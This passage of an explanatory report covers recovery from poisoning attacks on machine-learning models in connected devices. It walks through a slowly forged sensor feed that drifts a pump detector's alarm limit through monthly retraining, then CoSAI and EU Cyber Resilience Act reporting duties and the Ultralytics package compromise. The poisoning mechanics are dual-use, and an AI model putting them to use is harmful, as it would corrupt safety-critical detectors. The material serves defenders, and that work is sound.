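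1. The software scans the training data for unusual labels or a shift in the distribution of values.
2. A person reviews the results, compares them with known signs of poisoning and confirms how likely an attack is.

The workflow then ends, whatever the reviewer has found. It has no step for quarantining the data, withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version. Elsewhere in the document, CoSAI recommends that every playbook include containment, recovery and a communication plan. Its playbook for an AI agent with a corrupted memory does have staff isolate the session, delete or relabel the malicious records, and retrain or reset the agent if necessary.

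If the scan compares new data only with last month's, it may also miss gradual poisoning, such as the forged pump readings that rose by 9% a month. The playbook doesn't specify which earlier data to use for the comparison.

CoSAI's general workflow covers most of the missing steps. Responders make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containing the attack. They then remove the poisoned data, restore a secure version of the model and try to reproduce the attack. They resume service in phases, with management approval and extra monitoring, and review the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it.

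The response plan officially covers large language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents. Some of the framework's examples involve connected devices, such as a car that misreads an altered road sign, but a factory would have to adapt the plan.

### A poisoned fault detector

For example, the pump's anomaly detector retrains every month on the readings it accepted, and an attacker has been forging those readings for almost a year. An operator then hears grinding. The sensor reports a vibration of 5.6 mm/s and the detector's output is "normal", but a handheld meter shows 7 mm/s.

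At first, the staff can't know whether this is an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. A faulty sensor is the obvious explanation here. The engineers should save the evidence anyway, because they can't recover it later if the cause turns out to be an attack.

The engineers need copies of the gateway's model and alarm limit, all earlier versions of both, the archived readings, the update logs and the sensor's software. Brennen, who works for the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, also recommends chain-of-custody instructions, so that investigators know who has handled each item. The engineers should also pause the monthly retraining and any automatic deletion of old logs.

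If a pump may fail within minutes, the operators can stop it or switch to a spare before doing this copying, since neither action changes the model. Restarting the gateway is riskier because it clears the working memory, which may hold the only evidence of a bit-flip attack.

Someone also needs the authority to act. In CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and legal staff advise. The table does not include a plant operator. CoSAI expects organisations to adapt it, and a factory should add whoever is responsible for the pump's safe operation.

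While the detector is out of use, the factory could rely on a simple alarm that sounds above 4 mm/s. The alarm needs its own sensor, because the attacker could keep an alarm on the existing sensor silent by reporting 3 mm/s. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so the factory may need this arrangement for a while. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use.

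### Dating the corruption

The engineers next have to find a version of the detector from before the attack. Testing saved versions on recordings of worn bearings works well after sudden poisoning, but it can mislead them here. Version 0 is the last one trained on genuine readings, and the attacker has raised the readings by 9% every month since:

| Version | Alarm limit (mm/s) | Alarm at 2.5 mm/s | Alarm at 5 mm/s |
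|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.61 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 4.78 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 5.21 | No | No |
| 11 (in use) | 5.68 | No | No |

Version 10 is the first to fail a test recording at 5 mm/s, so the engineers might reinstall version 9. But version 9 was trained on nine months of forged readings and would miss a bearing that vibrates at 4.5 mm/s. Version 2 would fail a more sensitive test at 2.5 mm/s, but version 1, which is also poisoned, would still pass.

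An independent measurement is better evidence. Suppose a mechanic checks the pump with a handheld meter every three months. At one visit, just before the forgery began, the meter and the sensor both showed 2.0. At the next visit, the meter still showed 2.0, but the sensor reported 2.6. The engineers can conclude that the forgery began between the two visits, so version 0 is the latest version they can trust.

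Version 0 is also a year old. If the factory has since fitted a new motor that vibrates more, the old detector may raise false alarms until it is retrained on new readings. Those readings should come from a replacement sensor, and the forged ones must stay out of the training data. If the manufacturer pooled this pump's readings with other customers' readings, it needs to check their detectors too.

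### Testing and returning to service

CoSAI advises reproducing the attack, which the engineers can do by feeding the forged readings to version 0 on a spare gateway. The first month's average of 2.18 doesn't trigger an alarm, but the second month's average of about 2.38 does.

That result holds only while the detector's limit stays fixed. If the test includes monthly retraining, the detector learns from the first month's readings, raises its limit to 2.40 and accepts the second month's readings too. The whole attack then succeeds again, even though the rollback restored a clean model. The factory therefore has to change how the detector retrains, for example by requiring an engineer's approval before the limit can go above 2.4. It also has to close the route the attacker used to reach the sensor.

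CISA and its partners recommend starting such tests on separate test equipment and moving to more realistic hardware before testing in production. The manufacturer can then install the repaired detector on a few gateways before releasing it to the rest.

A small trial will probably miss a rare problem. If the new version fails on 2% of pumps, a trial on 10 randomly chosen pumps has about an 18% chance of including at least one that fails, and a trial on 50 has about a 64% chance. Running the new version on healthy pumps also doesn't show whether the alarm works, so the trial should include the recordings of worn bearings, with the control functions disconnected.

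### How much experiments support each step

The guides don't rate the evidence for their recommendations. The experiments described in earlier sections support some steps better than others:

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Save evidence | Indirect: methods for tracing poison need the training data and an input that the model got wrong |
| Switch to a fallback | Good for replacing false sensor readings on drones and rovers, but these tests didn't cover manual control of a factory |
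| Date the corruption | Some for tracing harmful training records, but not for a slow attack through factory sensors |
| Restore or retrain the model | Good when the owner has identified all the poison, much weaker when some remains |
| Test the repair | Good evidence that a test with only the original trigger can miss a surviving backdoor |
| Release in stages | Little direct evidence for repaired models: the case for it comes mainly from ordinary software updates |

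Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately rather than as one complete recovery.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain attacks on connected products, which the law calls "products with digital elements". *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, lists industrial controllers, IoT gateways and production-line sensors among these products. Most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

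Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that a malicious actor is known to be using. The other is a severe incident, such as one that introduces malicious code into a product or damages its ability to protect data. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

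| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers file each report once through a platform run by ENISA, and the platform passes it to the relevant national response teams. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the platform is live. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

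The reporting deadlines run from the time an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. If the pump's manufacturer reached that point at 9 am on a Monday, it would have to send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday. In the early warning, the manufacturer only has to indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available, so it can send the warning even though it may not yet know how the attacker forged the readings.

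Whether an attack on a model is reportable depends on how the attacker carried it out. If the attacker used a flaw in the gateway's software to forge readings, the manufacturer would have an exploited vulnerability to report. An attack that misled the detector by shaking the pump's housing is harder to classify, because the sensor and software worked as designed. The act allows voluntary reports, which Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering in uncertain cases.

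These duties fall on the manufacturer, not on the factory that uses the pump. The factory may have to report a significant incident separately under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential and important organisations.

The reporting duty also covers products sold before September 2026, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for past attacks, but a customer's complaint can be enough to start the reporting period. Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty doesn't require the manufacturer to repair an unsupported device, so its owner may receive a warning but no fix.

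### The Ultralytics compromise

One of the best-documented recoveries involves a Python package that Ultralytics publishes for its YOLO models, which find and label objects in images. Developers run these models on servers and on edge devices such as cameras. The package had been downloaded about 61 million times when an attacker put malicious code into four of its releases in December 2024.

The attacker first exploited the automated workflow that builds each release. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the attacker inserted the malicious code after the developers' code review, so the source code on GitHub differed from the package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most users install Python software.

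| Release | What it contained | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | A program that mines cryptocurrency | The project, through its compromised build workflow |
| 8.3.42 | The same program | The project, as an intended fix |
| 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 | No malicious code | The project |
| 8.3.45 | Code that sent out file listings and environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys | The attacker |
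| 8.3.46 | A cryptocurrency miner for Linux | The attacker |

Users noticed the attack through its side effects. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes one report of the mismatch between GitHub and PyPI, and another of processor use jumping to 100% after an update. The developers stopped automatic releases while they investigated.

The first attempt at recovery failed because the developers hadn't found the cause. They built version 8.3.42 to replace the malicious release, but the compromised workflow added the same code to it. They released a clean version, 8.3.43, later the same day, 5 December.

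Two days later, after the developers had restored the software, the attacker published two more malicious releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces these to an access token that nobody had revoked, possibly left over from before the project changed how it published releases.

PyPI's records of how each release was built helped investigators distinguish the two routes. The first two malicious releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, had records from the normal workflow, which pointed to the source code or the build process. The last two had no such records, which pointed to the token. Because the records for the first two were genuine, a user who checked only where a release came from would have accepted both.

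PyPI has removed all four releases. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, advised anyone who had installed one of them to:

- uninstall the package
- stop the miner and delete its file
- run a full antivirus scan
- check cloud bills for unexplained use
- look for exposed passwords and keys, and replace access tokens where necessary.

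PyPI gives stricter advice to developers whose own projects are compromised, telling them to delete the bad releases and replace all long-lived secrets, since an attacker has probably copied them.

This advice suits people who manage their own computers. The owner of a camera with the package built in usually can't uninstall it and has to wait for the manufacturer's update. A manufacturer that shipped such a release today would probably also have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the release would introduce malicious code into the product.

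Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used a malicious model file. Security scanners had flagged several Ultralytics models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the researchers concluded that a legitimate function had triggered false alarms. The attacker had changed the Python code that loads and runs the models, not the weights, so users needed clean software rather than a retrained model. A miner could still have slowed an object detector by using processor time. Anyone whose access keys leaked through version 8.3.45 would also have had reason to check their stored models and training data.

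The number of edge devices that ran the malicious code is unknown. Release 8.3.45 sent its data to a free web service that kept only the first 100 requests from each of two operating systems. Linux requests reached the limit in 43 seconds. Each run of the code made two requests, and 44 of the 50 recorded Linux runs and all 50 macOS runs appear to have taken place on GitHub's automated build service. The log therefore shows how quickly automated systems installed the release, but provides little information about cameras.

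### What is missing from the record

Other public cases also reveal little about how to repair a damaged model. After researchers attacked its Gemini assistant, Google mainly added checks around the model. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline instead of returning a repaired version to service.

Four of the five case studies in CoSAI's framework are based on research attacks on language models and related systems. The fifth is the Capital One data breach, a conventional break-in to cloud storage. None covers a poisoned model in a factory or a household device.

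There also appears to be no survey of how often organisations use rollback, retraining, unlearning or replacement after an attack on machine learning in a connected system. Brennen writes that few organisations are prepared for AI failures, but that does not show how they respond when an attack succeeds.

A survey would need about 96 victims to estimate, within 10 percentage points, what share of them used rollback. In the 2022 practitioner survey, five of 139 respondents were victims. At that rate, researchers would have to question about 2,700 people, and many more if they counted only attacks on connected devices.

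Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act could eventually provide better data, because the 72-hour notification must describe the corrective measures the manufacturer has taken or planned. But these reports go to ENISA and the national response teams, so researchers will learn from them only if the authorities publish summaries that separate attacks on models from other attacks.
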